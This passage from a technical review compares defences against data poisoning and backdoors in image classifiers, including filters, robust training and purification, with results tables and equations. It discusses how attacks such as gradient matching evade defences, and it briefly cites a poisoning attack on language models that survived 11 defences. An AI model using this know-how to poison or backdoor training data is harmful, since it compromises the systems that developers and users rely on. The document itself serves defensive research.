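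The choice of $k$ explains little. Hong and colleagues set it to 500, below the recommended minimum of twice the number of poisons, but Han and colleagues saw the same pattern with $k$ set to the class size of 5,000. They also tested Meta-Sift, which picks out a clean subset of a poisoned dataset, and used its ranking to discard the 1,000 most suspicious images. The table compares the tests that used a perturbation bound of 16.

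| Filter | Poisons removed, of 500 | Clean images removed | Attack success, before and after | Clean accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep k-NN (Hong and colleagues) | 31 | 464 | 65%, 3% | 92.3%, 86.3% |
| Deep k-NN (Han and colleagues) | 39 | 186 | 95%, 10% | 94.9%, 90.1% |
| Meta-Sift (Han and colleagues) | 51 | 949 | 95%, 40% | 94.9%, 89.5% |

In Han and colleagues' from-scratch tests, every defence lowered accuracy by about four to seven percentage points, whether it removed 0.4% of the training images or 40%. Removing 1% of the images should not lower accuracy by six points, so something else may have differed between the defended and undefended runs, such as the training recipe. That difference could also have weakened the attack.

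That can't be the whole explanation, because Meta-Sift and Deep k-NN reduced accuracy by similar amounts and removed similar numbers of poisons. Over the three perturbation bounds that Han and colleagues tested, the attack succeeded in 24 of 60 trials after Meta-Sift and in 5 of 60 after Deep k-NN. Deep k-NN may have removed the poisons that the attack depended on. This is plausible because Yang and colleagues found that about 40 of 500 poisons can be enough for an attack on a model trained from scratch, and that those few also move away from their own class during training. A control run with the same recipe and an equal number of randomly chosen images removed would show how much of the effect came from the filter.

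Against Bullseye polytope, by contrast, deep k-NN removed 431 of 500 poisons and only 63 clean images in Hong and colleagues' fine-tuning test, yet the attack still succeeded in 25% of trials. A single poison can be enough when most of the network is frozen, so the 69 remaining poisons are a serious threat. The number of poisons removed is therefore a poor measure of a filter's value unless the attack success rate is reported too.

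### Can any filter work without assumptions?

Khaddaj and colleagues argue that no method can detect backdoors in general without assuming something about the data or the attack. They say a learning algorithm treats a planted trigger like any other feature that predicts a label. They pasted computer-generated hats onto cat pictures in ImageNet, without changing the labels, and trained a classifier. Adding a hat to a picture of something else then made the model more likely to classify it as a cat. A dataset in which many cats happened to wear hats could have the same effect without an attacker.

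Some natural features behave like triggers. Adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ordinary ImageNet model classify it as a tennis ball. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports that most kinds of planted backdoor have natural counterparts in models trained on clean data. These demonstrations make it hard to see how a filter could tell planted triggers from natural ones by looking at the data alone, though they don't formally prove that it's impossible.

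Khaddaj and colleagues therefore make their own assumption explicit, which is that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. Let $g(k)$ be the model's average performance on examples with some feature when $k$ training examples contain it. The strength of the feature is

$$s(k)=g(k+1)-g(k),$$

the gain from one more example. A picture of a rare dog breed has a large effect on how well a model recognises that breed, while another picture with grass in it changes little. An effective trigger must be strong at some point, because the model has to go from ignoring it to obeying it as the number of poisoned examples grows.

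To estimate these strengths, the researchers trained 100,000 models on random parts of CIFAR-10 for each attack, then searched for the group of images that most improved the model's performance on one another. They proved that the group with the largest such effect identifies the poisoned images if the assumption holds and the estimates are accurate enough, but they had to approximate the search. After filtering, accuracy on triggered images was between 83% and 85% for all eight backdoors, close to accuracy on clean images. In one case, with 5% of the data poisoned, the assumption failed at first because half the dataset already contained so many poisoned images that one more made no difference, and the researchers had to train on smaller parts.

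Khaddaj and colleagues' definitions cover only attacks with triggers, and their argument applies only partly to gradient matching. A lightly perturbed frog with the right label is a legitimate training example, and clean datasets also contain images that happen to push a model towards a particular mistake. A filter for these attacks therefore needs an assumption too. But the targeted airplane has no added pattern, so there may be no feature linking it to the poisons. The search for images that help one another could also fail, because the attack mainly affects a target that isn't in the training set.

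Gradient matching may give defenders an advantage because its optimised pixel changes, unlike hats, generally do not occur in ordinary photographs. If those changes leave a common trace, a filter could search for it without knowing the target.

### Starting from something trusted

A defender who has trusted data can compare suspect examples with it. Many published methods need a lot of it, from 100 to 10,000 images in CIFAR-10, and they depend on that data being clean. Han and colleagues cite a test of five of these methods in which performance collapsed when less than 1% of the trusted set was poisoned. One of the methods used 100 trusted images, and a single poisoned image was enough to make it fail.

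*Pick your Poison* (Lukas and Kerschbaum, 2023) repairs the trained model and leaves the training data unchanged. It uses trusted clean images amounting to 1% of CIFAR-10 (500 images) and 2.5% of ImageNet. The defender copies the suspect model and trains the copy on these images, with penalties that keep its parameters close to the original's but push its internal features away from the original's. This training preserves the model's normal behaviour but does nothing to preserve its response to the trigger. A second method looks for a pattern that fools the original model but not the repaired one, which would be evidence of a backdoor.

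The repairs countered all the data-poisoning attacks tested and lowered accuracy by at most two percentage points. All of those attacks used triggers, so the results do not show whether 1% clean data would help against gradient matching. Gradient matching uses no trigger, so the detection method would have nothing to reconstruct. Repair might still work if retraining happened to disturb whatever makes the model misclassify the target.

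De Gaspari and colleagues' defence for fine-tuning needs no trusted images, but it needs a pre-trained network that the attacker has not poisoned. For each image, the defender records the mean and variance of the network's activity at many layers and compares them with the averages for every class. If the closest class differs from the image's label, the defender discards the image. De Gaspari and colleagues assume that an effective poison must move towards the target's class at many depths of the network, whichever attack produced it.

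There is a mathematical reason to expect this of gradient matching when only the last layer trains. The gradient for that layer is the product of the prediction error and the image's features. For a single poison with features $h_i$ and a target with features $h_t$, the cosine similarity of the two gradients is

$$\cos(\text{error}_t,\text{error}_i)\times\cos(h_t,h_i).$$

If a poison's features have a cosine similarity of 0.5 with the target's, the cosine similarity of their gradients is at most 0.5, so a close gradient match requires similar features. The attack matches the average gradient of many poisons, so each poison can match less closely on its own. When the whole network trains, the gradient includes every layer and this limit no longer applies.

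In this setting, only 4% of the gradient-matching attacks that had worked without a defence still worked with the filter, averaged over four architectures and perturbation bounds from 10 to 30, and the model lost almost no accuracy. The figure was 3% for feature collision and 4% for bullseye polytope. Most of the poisons that escaped the filter had no effect on the model. When De Gaspari and colleagues pre-trained a network on a different collection of images, the figure for gradient matching was 2%.

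All of these tests used poisoned ship images and frog targets, and the attacks were standard versions, not adapted to evade the layer-by-layer comparison. The method does not yet extend to training from scratch, where the defender has no trusted network to supply the measurements.

SAGE, the method of Han and colleagues, does apply to training from scratch. It uses 22 verified CIFAR-10 images, two clean ones from each class and two confirmed poisons. The defender first trains a network on CIFAR-100, a separate collection, to place images of the same class close together. Each suspect image $i$ then receives the score

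$$\hat g_i=\frac{\sum_j e^{\tau\,\mathrm{sim}(i,j)}\,g_j}{\sum_j e^{\tau\,\mathrm{sim}(i,j)}},$$

where the sums run over the verified images, $g_j$ is 1 for a poison and 0 for a clean image, $\mathrm{sim}$ is the cosine similarity of features, and $\tau$ controls how much the closest matches dominate. If two verified images dominate the sums, a poison with weight 3 and a clean image with weight 1, the score is 0.75. The defender removes any image that scores 0.5 or more.

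Against gradient matching, SAGE found on average 480–496 of the 500 poisons and removed fewer than 900 images in total. The attack's success rate fell from 75–100% to 0–5%, over 20 trials per perturbation bound. This suggests that the perturbations leave a common trace, even though Geiping and colleagues found none in the distances they measured. Clean accuracy fell by about five points, as it did with the other filters in these from-scratch tests.

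SAGE also stopped feature collision and bullseye polytope on CIFAR-10. It was less effective against four clean-label backdoors, which still succeeded between 13% and 46% of the time. On TinyImageNet it found only half of the bullseye polytope poisons, though this still reduced the attack's success rate from 30% to 10%.

The two confirmed poisons are hard to obtain. If 1% of the data is poisoned, a defender who picks images at random has to check about 200 to find two, assuming they recognise every poison they see, and human inspectors miss most such poisons. The defender also learns from the two poisons which class the attacker used, which narrows the search from 50,000 images to 5,000. The choice of clean examples matters too. When Han and colleagues chose them without balancing the classes, SAGE removed between 1,500 and 2,200 clean images.

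Han and colleagues did not test what happens if a poison gets into the verified clean set, or if the attacker plans for SAGE. They suggest that an attacker could make the poisons less similar to one another, so that two known examples would no longer be enough to find the rest. Each poison might then be less effective, but nobody has yet measured how well the attack would still work.

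## Can training be made to resist poisoned examples?

Several training methods make gradient matching fail in nearly every published trial. They lower accuracy, take more computing time, or do both, and none has a guarantee that holds against the 500 poisons of a typical CIFAR-10 attack. Most robust training changes how the model learns from every image, rather than deciding which images are bad, as a filter must. This reduces the poisons' influence or makes training depart from the course the attacker planned for.

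### Differentially private training

The usual way to train a deep network privately is DP-SGD, short for differentially private stochastic gradient descent. At each step, the developer computes a separate gradient for every example in the batch and shortens any that exceeds a length limit $C$. This is called clipping. With $C=1$, a gradient of (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8). The developer then adds random noise to the sum of the clipped gradients $g_i$ and takes an ordinary step with learning rate $\alpha$ and batch size $B$:

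$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\frac{\alpha}{B}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{B} g_i\,\min\Big(1,\frac{C}{\|g_i\|}\Big)+\text{noise}\Big].$$

Clipping limits how far one example can move the parameters, and the noise obscures the movement that remains.

Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, derived a guarantee against poisoning from the definition of privacy. Let $e^{\epsilon}$ be the largest factor by which changing one example can multiply the probability of any outcome. Because this factor compounds, $k$ poisons can multiply the probability by at most $e^{k\epsilon}$, a property known as group privacy. Their theorem covers any cost the attacker wants to reduce. For a targeted attack, let $p$ be the probability that a model trained on clean data gives the target the attacker's label. After $k$ poisons, the probability is at most

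$$p_k\le e^{k\epsilon}\,p .$$

Suppose $\epsilon$ is 0.1 and $p$ is 0.1%. Ten poisons can raise the probability to at most 0.27%, and 50 poisons to at most about 15%. At 70 poisons the bound exceeds 100%, so it is useless. To limit the increase from 500 poisons to tenfold, $\epsilon$ would have to be below 0.0047, which is more than twenty times stricter than the strictest setting Ma and colleagues tested.

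DP-SGD normally satisfies a weaker definition, which allows an extra probability $\delta$ for each changed example. That margin compounds too, and the bound becomes

$$p_k\le e^{k\epsilon}\,p+\delta\,\frac{e^{k\epsilon}-1}{e^{\epsilon}-1}.$$

With $\epsilon=1$ and $\delta=0.05$, the bound is 5% for one poisoned example, 19% for two and 56% for three, even if the clean model would never make the error. With four, it exceeds 100%.

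Ma and colleagues tested private versions of logistic and ridge regression, which are much simpler than deep networks. Their attacks grew stronger as they raised the number of poisoned examples from 20 to 100. On a set of 310 orthopaedic patients, with $\epsilon$ at 0.1, the attacks pushed the private models towards classifying ten abnormal spines as normal. But the attacks always did less damage than the theorem allows. Ma and colleagues suggest that their attacks may have been too weak, or that the bound may be loose because it uses only the privacy property and ignores how the model learns.

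### Clipping and noise without the guarantee

If the guarantee is too weak to matter, a developer can still use the clipping and noise, and choose settings for accuracy instead of privacy. Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020) tested this in *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*. They had observed that poisons tend to produce gradients that are longer than those of clean examples and point in different directions. In one successful attack with a single poison, the poison's gradient was on average 7.46 times as long as a clean one. With DP-SGD, the ratio fell to 1.14 and the attack failed.

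Clipping gradients and adding noise to them worked fairly well against single clean-label poisons added while the developer retrained an existing model. On small pictures of clothing, clipping alone cut the attack success rate to 1.33%, and adding noise cut it to zero. On CIFAR-10, clipping alone cut the rate from 50% to 21% but reduced the model's accuracy by almost half. Combining clipping with noise gave about the same protection and reduced accuracy by 15%.

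Clipping was much less effective against several poisons at once. On a set of shopping records, the attack still succeeded more than 94% of the time at every clipping limit, although the average number of poisons it needed rose from about one to more than five. Clipping shortens a gradient without changing its direction, so an attacker can compensate by adding more poisons whose gradients point the same way. The same reasoning applies to gradient matching, since in the two-parameter example above, clipping the poisons' gradient from (4, 3) to (0.8, 0.6) leaves its cosine similarity with the attacker's gradient at 0.96.

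Noise can break up the shared direction, but Hong and colleagues needed a lot of it. In a logistic regression model, enough noise to bring the multiple-poison attack down to 7% also reduced the model's accuracy by three-quarters. They suggest scaling the noise to the size of recent gradients, since a fixed amount does more harm late in training, when clean gradients are small. Their method also failed against a strong indiscriminate attack. With poisons equal to 40% of the clean data, accuracy fell by 18% without the defence and by 22% with one of the clipping limits they tried.

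### Training on simulated poisons

Adversarial training is the best-known defence against evasion attacks. At each step, the developer perturbs the training images to make the model's loss as high as possible within a perturbation bound, then trains on the perturbed images with their correct labels. In symbols, the developer looks for

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\Delta}\ \mathcal{L}\big(F(x+\Delta,\theta),\,y\big)\Big].$$

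Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2021), in *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*, replaced the simulated evasion attack with a simulated poisoning attack. The defender doesn't know the real target, so the method uses random training images as stand-ins. For every batch, the developer:

1. splits the images at random into stand-in poisons and stand-in targets;
2. chooses a wrong label for the targets, namely the most common label among the poisons;
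3. runs a short poisoning attack, such as gradient matching, that perturbs the poisons to push the current model towards that wrong label;
4. trains on both groups with their original labels.

The model thus learns from each set of poisons alongside the correctly labelled images that those poisons would otherwise cause it to misclassify. Geiping and colleagues examined the features of a defended model and found that it assigned poisons near the target to the target's class. In the airplane example, the model would treat such a frog as a mislabelled airplane.

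When the defence used three-quarters of each training batch as poisons, gradient matching's success rate on CIFAR-10 fell from 90% to no successes in 20 trials, though the true rate could still be as high as about 14%. The result is more convincing than most because the attacker knew the defence and prepared the poisons on a model trained with it. Clean accuracy fell from 92.0% to 88.3%, and training took more than four hours instead of 16 minutes.

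Training against simulated gradient-matching attacks also helped against other attacks, for example cutting MetaPoison's success rate from 69.5% to 10%. The protection carried over less well between visible backdoor triggers. Training with patches of random noise cut the success rate of a noisy trigger from 70% to 30%, but that of a Firefox logo only from 80% to 66%. A developer who simulates the wrong kind of attack may therefore get little protection.

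The method was also less attractive when only the last layer was trainable. In that setting, bullseye polytope attacks still succeeded 10% of the time when three-quarters of the batch served as poisons and 70% of the time when half did. Two filters stopped every attack and barely changed accuracy, though Geiping and colleagues had supplied them with the exact number of poisons.

### Dropping examples with isolated gradients

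Yang and colleagues combined filtering with robust training. They built on their finding that when a model trains from scratch, only a few of the poisons make the attack succeed. The gradients of these effective poisons move away from their class. They also differ from one another, because each poison began as a different image, so the effective poisons become isolated. These poisons do not have the highest loss or the lowest confidence, and dropping images by either measure missed many of them and removed more clean data.

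The method is called EPIC, for Effective Poison Identification. After a warm-up period of normal training, the developer picks medoids in each class every few passes. These are examples chosen so that every other example in the class has a gradient similar to one of theirs. The developer assigns each remaining example to its nearest medoid, then drops from the training data any medoid with no other example assigned to it. To save time, the method compares only the gradients at the input to the last layer.

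Yang and colleagues proved a result about training after these deletions. Let $\eta$ be the step size, $G$ the greatest length of the gradient on the full dataset, and $\rho$ the amount by which the deletions change that gradient. Their theorem bounds the training loss after $t$ steps:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta_t)\le(1-\eta\mu)^t\,\mathcal{L}(\theta_0)+\frac{\rho\,(2G-\rho)}{2\mu}.$$

The first term shrinks towards zero and the second is a floor. If $\mu=0.5$, $G=1$ and $\rho=0.1$, the floor is 0.19.

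The theorem assumes that $\tfrac12\|\nabla\mathcal{L}\|^2\ge\mu\mathcal{L}$ throughout training, so training cannot stall while the loss is high. It also assumes that the gradient has bounded length and doesn't change too abruptly. Yang and colleagues argue that these conditions are likely to hold after the warm-up, but they don't check them. The theorem also needs $\rho$ to be the length of the difference between the two gradients, but the paper defines it as the difference between their lengths. If the deletions reversed the gradient, its length would stay the same, yet every step would raise the loss.

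Even when its assumptions hold, the theorem concerns accuracy, not security. Its loss is computed on the full dataset, which includes the poisons but not the target. A developer who deleted nothing would have $\rho=0$ and the best possible bound, but every poison would still be in the dataset.

The evidence that EPIC stops attacks is therefore experimental. On 100 poisoned datasets from the standard benchmark, it cut gradient matching's success rate from 45% to 2.3%, while accuracy fell from 95.0% to 92.5%. A stricter setting reduced the success rate to 0.7% and accuracy to 87.1%. With the milder setting, training took 110 minutes instead of 78. In a shorter training run, EPIC took 22 minutes, compared with about two hours for training on simulated poisons.

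### Adding noise to the images

Poisons may also be fragile. Liu, Yang and Mirzasoleiman (2022) found in *Friendly Noise against Adversarial Noise* that effective poisons sit in small regions where the training loss is unusually high and changes sharply. A slight further change to a poisoned image can ruin its match with the attacker's gradient.

Large random noise would provide that change but can harm accuracy. Liu and colleagues therefore compute "friendly" noise for each image $x_i$, which is as large as possible while hardly affecting the model's output. After five passes of training, the developer solves

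$$\epsilon_i=\arg\min_{\|\epsilon\|_\infty\le\zeta}\ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(F(x_i+\epsilon,\theta)\,\|\,F(x_i,\theta)\big)-\lambda\|\epsilon\|_2 .$$

Here $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much the output probabilities change, $\lambda$ sets the weight of the reward for larger noise, and $\zeta$ limits the noise at each pixel. The friendly noise then stays fixed, and the developer adds a smaller amount of fresh random noise to every image on every pass.

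On 20 datasets poisoned by gradient matching, combining friendly and random noise reduced the attack's success rate from 75% to zero and accuracy from 93.5% to 91.5%. The friendly noise may not have been necessary, because one type of random noise alone, at twice the strength, did as well, with a success rate of zero and an accuracy of 91.6%. Friendly noise alone, also at twice the strength, left a success rate of 10%.

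The defence was weaker when only the last layer was trainable. The bullseye polytope attack still succeeded in 35% of trials, and accuracy fell from 92% to 79%.

### How the methods compare

In their 2024 paper on diffusion denoising, a purification method, Hong and colleagues compared several training-time defences on CIFAR-10, with a perturbation bound of 16 and 100 trials per attack. They tested gradient matching when training from scratch and bullseye polytope when adapting a pre-trained model.

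| Defence | Gradient matching: clean accuracy | Gradient matching: attack success | Bullseye polytope: clean accuracy | Bullseye polytope: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3% | 65% | 93.5% | 100% |
| DP-SGD | 76.0% | 4% | 93.9% | 7% |
| Adversarial training | 66.5% | 2% | 90.3% | 96% |
| Friendly noise | 87.6% | 8% | 90.2% | 10% |

Friendly noise offers the best balance here, because the defences differ greatly in accuracy against gradient matching but only slightly in attack success. The difference between two and eight successes in 100 trials could be due to chance. An inaccurate model also produces some apparent successes without any poisoning. A model with 66.5% accuracy misclassifies about a third of its test images, so on average it gives any particular wrong label to about 3.7% of all test images.

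The adversarial training in the table is the ordinary kind, designed to defend against evasion attacks. Hong and colleagues left out the version with simulated poisons because it might overfit to the simulated attack. They suggest that ordinary adversarial training failed against bullseye polytope because the poisons are already adversarial examples, so training may not perturb them much further. Geiping and colleagues used stronger training, with a bound of 8 instead of 4, and reduced bullseye polytope's success rate to 5%, but accuracy fell to 78%.

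Other results also differ between papers. In this comparison, DP-SGD limited bullseye polytope to a 7% success rate without reducing accuracy, whereas in Geiping and colleagues' tests the attack still succeeded 85% of the time when the noise was heavy enough to reduce accuracy to 70%. Hong and colleagues ran DP-SGD with $\epsilon=1$ and $\delta=0.05$. The formal guarantee for those settings is vacuous for four or more poisons, so it cannot explain why DP-SGD stopped most attacks that used 500.

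Liu and colleagues tested all the main methods against gradient matching, including the two missing from the table above. Without a defence, the attack succeeded in 15 of 20 trials and accuracy was 93.5%.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Attack success | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DP-SGD | 75.7% | 5% | 38 minutes |
| Adversarial training | 92.0% | 60% | 2 hours 37 minutes |
| Simulated poisons | 91.3% | 0% | 4 hours 30 minutes |
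| EPIC | 90.0% | 0% | 48 minutes |
| Friendly and random noise | 91.5% | 0% | 37 minutes |

The last three methods gave the same protection, as far as 20 trials can show, and their accuracies were within two points of one another. They differed mainly in computing time, with simulated poisons taking about six to seven times as long as the other two. DP-SGD was as quick as adding noise. It added only five minutes to a 78-minute run in Yang and colleagues' tests, although Hong and colleagues say it slows training by an order of magnitude. Its bigger drawback was lower accuracy, which fell by 14 to 22 points in the gradient-matching tests of Liu, Yang, Hong and their colleagues.

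Work from 2025 and 2026 gives little reason to rank these methods differently. SAGE, the 2026 filter from Han and colleagues, did about as well against gradient matching as friendly noise did in Hong and colleagues' comparison, with a similar loss of accuracy. But SAGE doesn't change the training procedure, and it needs examples already confirmed as poisoned. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) presents a framework for certificates, which addresses the missing guarantee but doesn't affect the ranking.

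### How much the success rates prove

An attack can fail because the defence removed its effect, or because the attacker prepared for a different training run. Geiping and colleagues point out that most changes to training, even a new learning rate, make the attacker's calculations less accurate. In one of Hong and colleagues' control runs, for example, starting from a model pre-trained on ImageNet instead of random parameters cut gradient matching's success rate from 65% to 14% with no defence.

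This may also help explain why Deep k-NN seemed to stop gradient matching in tests where it missed most of the poisons and accuracy fell by about five or six points. When Yang and colleagues and Liu and colleagues ran the filter, accuracy barely changed, and the attack success rate fell only from 25% to 21% in Yang's tests and stayed at 75% in Liu's. This strengthens the suspicion that a different training recipe weakened the attack in the tests where Deep k-NN seemed to work.

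A fair test lets the attacker design poisons with the defence in mind. Of the newer methods, only training on simulated poisons has passed such a test against gradient matching. Yang and colleagues discuss how an attacker might evade EPIC by making effective poisons cluster together. They expect this to take a lot of computation, but they did not try it.

Liu and colleagues argue that attackers cannot practically plan for their random noise, because even two possible values per pixel give $2^p$ patterns for an image with $p$ pixels. But an attacker doesn't need to consider every pattern. Random cropping and flipping also produce many versions of each image, and attackers who planned for them in the 2020 tests recovered most of their success by sampling those versions. Liu and colleagues' own adaptive test used sampled noise with Sleeper Agent, a clean-label backdoor attack, whose success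 against the defence rose from 22% to 31%. That increase is within the margin of error, so the test neither broke the defence nor showed that it is safe. They did not run the same test with gradient matching.

New attacks can also avoid the weakness that a defence exploits. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) describes a poisoning attack on language models that survived 11 defences applied to the training data, including one in which another model paraphrased every example.

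## Can the perturbations be removed while the images are kept?

Defenders can usually remove the perturbations and keep the images, at least against published attacks. On CIFAR-10, purifiers that rebuild every training image have cut gradient matching's success rate from 44–65% to 0–9%, while clean accuracy fell by two to six percentage points. One purifier also has a certificate, but it covers changes far smaller than those the attacks make.

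Purification adds noise, as friendly noise does, but then restores the picture with a generative model that has learned what ordinary images look like. The model fills in plausible detail, which is unlikely to include a perturbation tuned to match one particular gradient. Every image gets the same treatment, so the defender doesn't have to know which ones are poisoned.

### Noise, then restoration

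Hong and colleagues' 2024 work on denoising uses a diffusion model, a neural network trained to remove noise of known strength that its developers have added to images. Such a model can generate new images from pure noise, but a purifier starts from a real image with moderate noise and needs only one pass.

The defender adds noise to each training image $x$ to get $x+\sigma\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is drawn separately for each colour value from the standard normal distribution and $\sigma$ sets the strength of the noise. Diffusion models take noisy images in the form $\sqrt{\alpha}\,x+\sqrt{1-\alpha}\,\varepsilon$, so the defender picks the stage of the model's noise schedule at which $(1-\alpha)/\alpha=\sigma^2$. Colour values run from −1 to 1, so $\sigma=0.1$ gives a standard deviation of about 13 of the usual 255 colour levels, and $\sigma=0.25$ gives about 32. The attacks in the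 main tests could change each value by at most 16 levels.

### Results against seven attacks

Hong and colleagues ran seven clean-label attacks on CIFAR-10, testing each against 100 targets with up to 500 poisons. Four were targeted attacks (feature collision, convex polytope, bullseye polytope and gradient matching), and three planted backdoors.

Denoising worked best when the developer fine-tuned an existing model. In this setting, noise of 0.1 reduced the success rates of the three targeted attacks from 12–100% to 0–4%, even though the attacker knew the model. Accuracy fell only from about 93.5% to 93.3%. Two of the backdoor attacks succeeded at most 7% of the time without a defence, so they were weak tests of denoising.

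Training from scratch was harder to protect. The table shows the results for gradient matching when the attacker knew the model's architecture. In the last two columns, the attack's limit applied to the total change in each image, measured by the Euclidean norm (the square root of the sum of squared changes), instead of to the change in each pixel.

| Noise ($\sigma$) | Per-pixel limit: clean accuracy | Per-pixel limit: attack success | Euclidean limit: clean accuracy | Euclidean limit: attack success |
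|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3% | 65% | 92.2% | 71% |
| 0.1 | 86.5% | 9% | 86.4% | 54% |
| 0.25 | 71.9% | 3% | 72.3% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 46.0% | 9% | 46.7% | 11% |

Noise of 0.25 seems to remove the per-pixel attack's effect completely. At 71.9% accuracy, a model's ordinary mistakes would produce about three successes in 100 trials, as many as the attack had at this noise level. At noise of 0.1, ordinary mistakes would explain only one or two of the attack's nine successes. Noise above 0.25 only makes the model less accurate, and the "successes" rise with its error rate.

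The Euclidean attack survived light denoising much better, probably because a Euclidean limit lets the attacker concentrate the change on fewer pixels, where it can be much larger than the noise. Under a Euclidean limit, the success rate of Sleeper Agent, the one backdoor attack designed for training from scratch, rose from 40.5% to 66.5% with noise of 0.1, then fell to 19.5% with noise of 0.25. Denoising's good results at low noise therefore depend partly on the kind of perturbation the attacker uses.

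Hong and colleagues recovered some of the lost accuracy by starting from a model pre-trained on ImageNet. With noise of 0.25, accuracy rose from 71.9% to 79.0% and gradient matching never succeeded. But the pre-trained start alone stopped most of the attacks, which left fewer for denoising to prevent.

Their tests on TinyImageNet covered only three fine-tuning attacks, not gradient matching. With noise of 0.1, the success rate of feature collision fell from 79% to 3% and that of convex polytope from 95% to about 15%, but bullseye polytope still succeeded every time. Hong and colleagues report that noise of 0.25 reduced its success rate to 10–15%. When the attacker did not know the model, bullseye polytope's success rate rose from 9% to 33.3% with noise of 0.1. A rate of 33.3% cannot come from 100 trials, so some of these figures are probably based on fewer trials than the CIFAR-10 ones.

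### Other ways to rebuild an image

Bhat, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *PureGen*, restore images in many small steps instead of one. Their first method uses an energy-based model, a network $\mathcal{G}$ that assigns low values ("energy") to natural-looking images and high values to others. The defender repeatedly moves each image towards lower energy and adds a little noise:

$$x_{k+1}=x_k-\eta\,\nabla\mathcal{G}(x_k)+\sqrt{2\eta}\,\varepsilon_k ,$$

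where $\eta$ is the step size. If this continued for long enough, the image would lose all trace of its starting point, including what it was a picture of. Bhat and colleagues therefore stop early. After about 150 steps, a purified poison was closer to its original clean image than to its poisoned version.

Their second method is a diffusion model trained only on the first 250 of the usual 1,000 noise levels, which makes it worse at generating pictures from scratch but better at repairing them. Against a strong version of Narcissus, a clean-label backdoor attack, it gave higher accuracy and a lower attack success rate than a model trained on all 1,000.

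Branch, Pooladzandi and colleagues (2025), in *PUREVQ-GAN*, replaced the repeated steps with a single pass through a bottleneck. An encoder divides a CIFAR-10 image into an 8-by-8 grid and assigns each cell one of 512 learned codes, and a decoder rebuilds the image from the codes. Each code takes 9 bits, so the encoded image fills 72 bytes, compared with 3,072 for the original, which leaves little room for a subtle perturbation. The method is more than 50 times faster than purifiers that take many steps.

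The table compares how well these methods defend models trained from scratch against gradient matching. The CIFAR-10 figures for PureGen come from 100 attacks with a perturbation bound of 8, half the bound in Hong and colleagues' main tests.

| Purifier | CIFAR-10: clean accuracy | CIFAR-10: attack success | TinyImageNet: clean accuracy | TinyImageNet: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.8% | 44% | 65.2% | 26% |
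| JPEG compression | 90.0% | 0% | 60.0% | 10% |
| PureGen, energy-based | 93.0% | 1% | 63.3% | 2% |
| PureGen, diffusion | 90.9% | 0% | 50.5% | 0% |
| PureVQ-GAN | 92.8% | 0% | not reported | not reported |

JPEG compression, which saves space by discarding fine detail, stopped gradient matching on CIFAR-10 as completely as the generative models did, and it took very little computation. The generative models' advantage on this dataset was up to three points of accuracy. JPEG's success also suggests that the test was easy, since the attacker had not tried to produce perturbations that survive compression.

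PureGen is less effective against heavier poisoning. When Narcissus poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with a perturbation bound of 16, the attack succeeded 99% of the time without a defence, 78% after PureGen's energy-based method, and 69% after its diffusion method. Alternating the two methods lowered the success rate to 54%.

A purifier also has to be trained on images, which may themselves be poisoned. Bhat and colleagues trained theirs on images from outside CIFAR-10, because a model trained on CIFAR-10 would have learned from clean versions of the poisoned pictures, which they call "cheating". The same worry applies to any off-the-shelf model trained on the public dataset used in the test. Separately, they poisoned the purifiers' own training images with Narcissus. Both purifiers still worked, except that the energy-based one let the attack succeed 18% of the time when both sets of poisons used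 a bound of 16. Branch and colleagues trained their purifier on the poisoned dataset it was meant to clean, and it still stopped every gradient-matching attack.

*Mendata* (Huang, Gong and Reiter, 2023) starts from a small reference set in which most images are clean. The defender adds small perturbations to the remaining images until their features are distributed like those of the reference set. The defender measures the difference using the Wasserstein distance, the least total movement needed to turn one distribution into the other, and alternates between training a second neural network to estimate this distance and adjusting the images to reduce it. In the paper's tests on targeted attacks and backdoors, Mendata removed more of the attacks' effect than friendly noise did at similar accuracy.

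Mendata's weak point against gradient matching is its reference set, which must contain a much smaller share of poisons than the rest of the data. The set can come from a trusted source or from a filter. Deep k-NN misses most gradient-matching poisons, so a set chosen by a filter like it might contain nearly as large a share of poisons as the full dataset.

None of these tests of gradient matching let the attacker prepare for the purifier. *ECLIPSE* (2024), a diffusion purifier that needs very few clean images, withstood an adaptive attack, but it defends against indiscriminate poisoning. Other purifiers address different problems. *DataElixir* (Zhou, Lv and colleagues, 2024) purifies backdoored images and corrects their labels, and *Self-Purification Mitigates Backdoors in Multimodal Diffusion Language Models* (2026) extends purification to models that handle both images and text. *When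 and Where do Data Poisons Attack Textual Inversion?* (2025) includes JPEG compression in a defence for people who teach an image generator a new subject from a few pictures.

### How denoising can give a certificate

The results above come from a cheap form of purification. The developer cleans the data once and trains one model, or a small group (four in Hong and colleagues' from-scratch tests). This has no guarantee. To get a certificate, Hong and colleagues apply randomised smoothing, a technique first developed against evasion attacks, to the whole training set. For a given test image, the developer:

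1. adds fresh noise to every training image and denoises the result;
2. trains a model on this copy of the data and records the label it gives the test image;
3. repeats both steps, ideally thousands of times, and takes the most common label as the prediction;
4. uses the votes to calculate $p_A$, a cautious lower estimate of how often a new model would agree with that prediction.

If $p_A$ is above one half, then with high confidence no change to the training images smaller than

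$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$$

can change the prediction. Here $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ reverses it. For example, $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$ is about 1.28, so if 90% of models agree and $\sigma$ is 0.25, the radius $R$ is 0.32.

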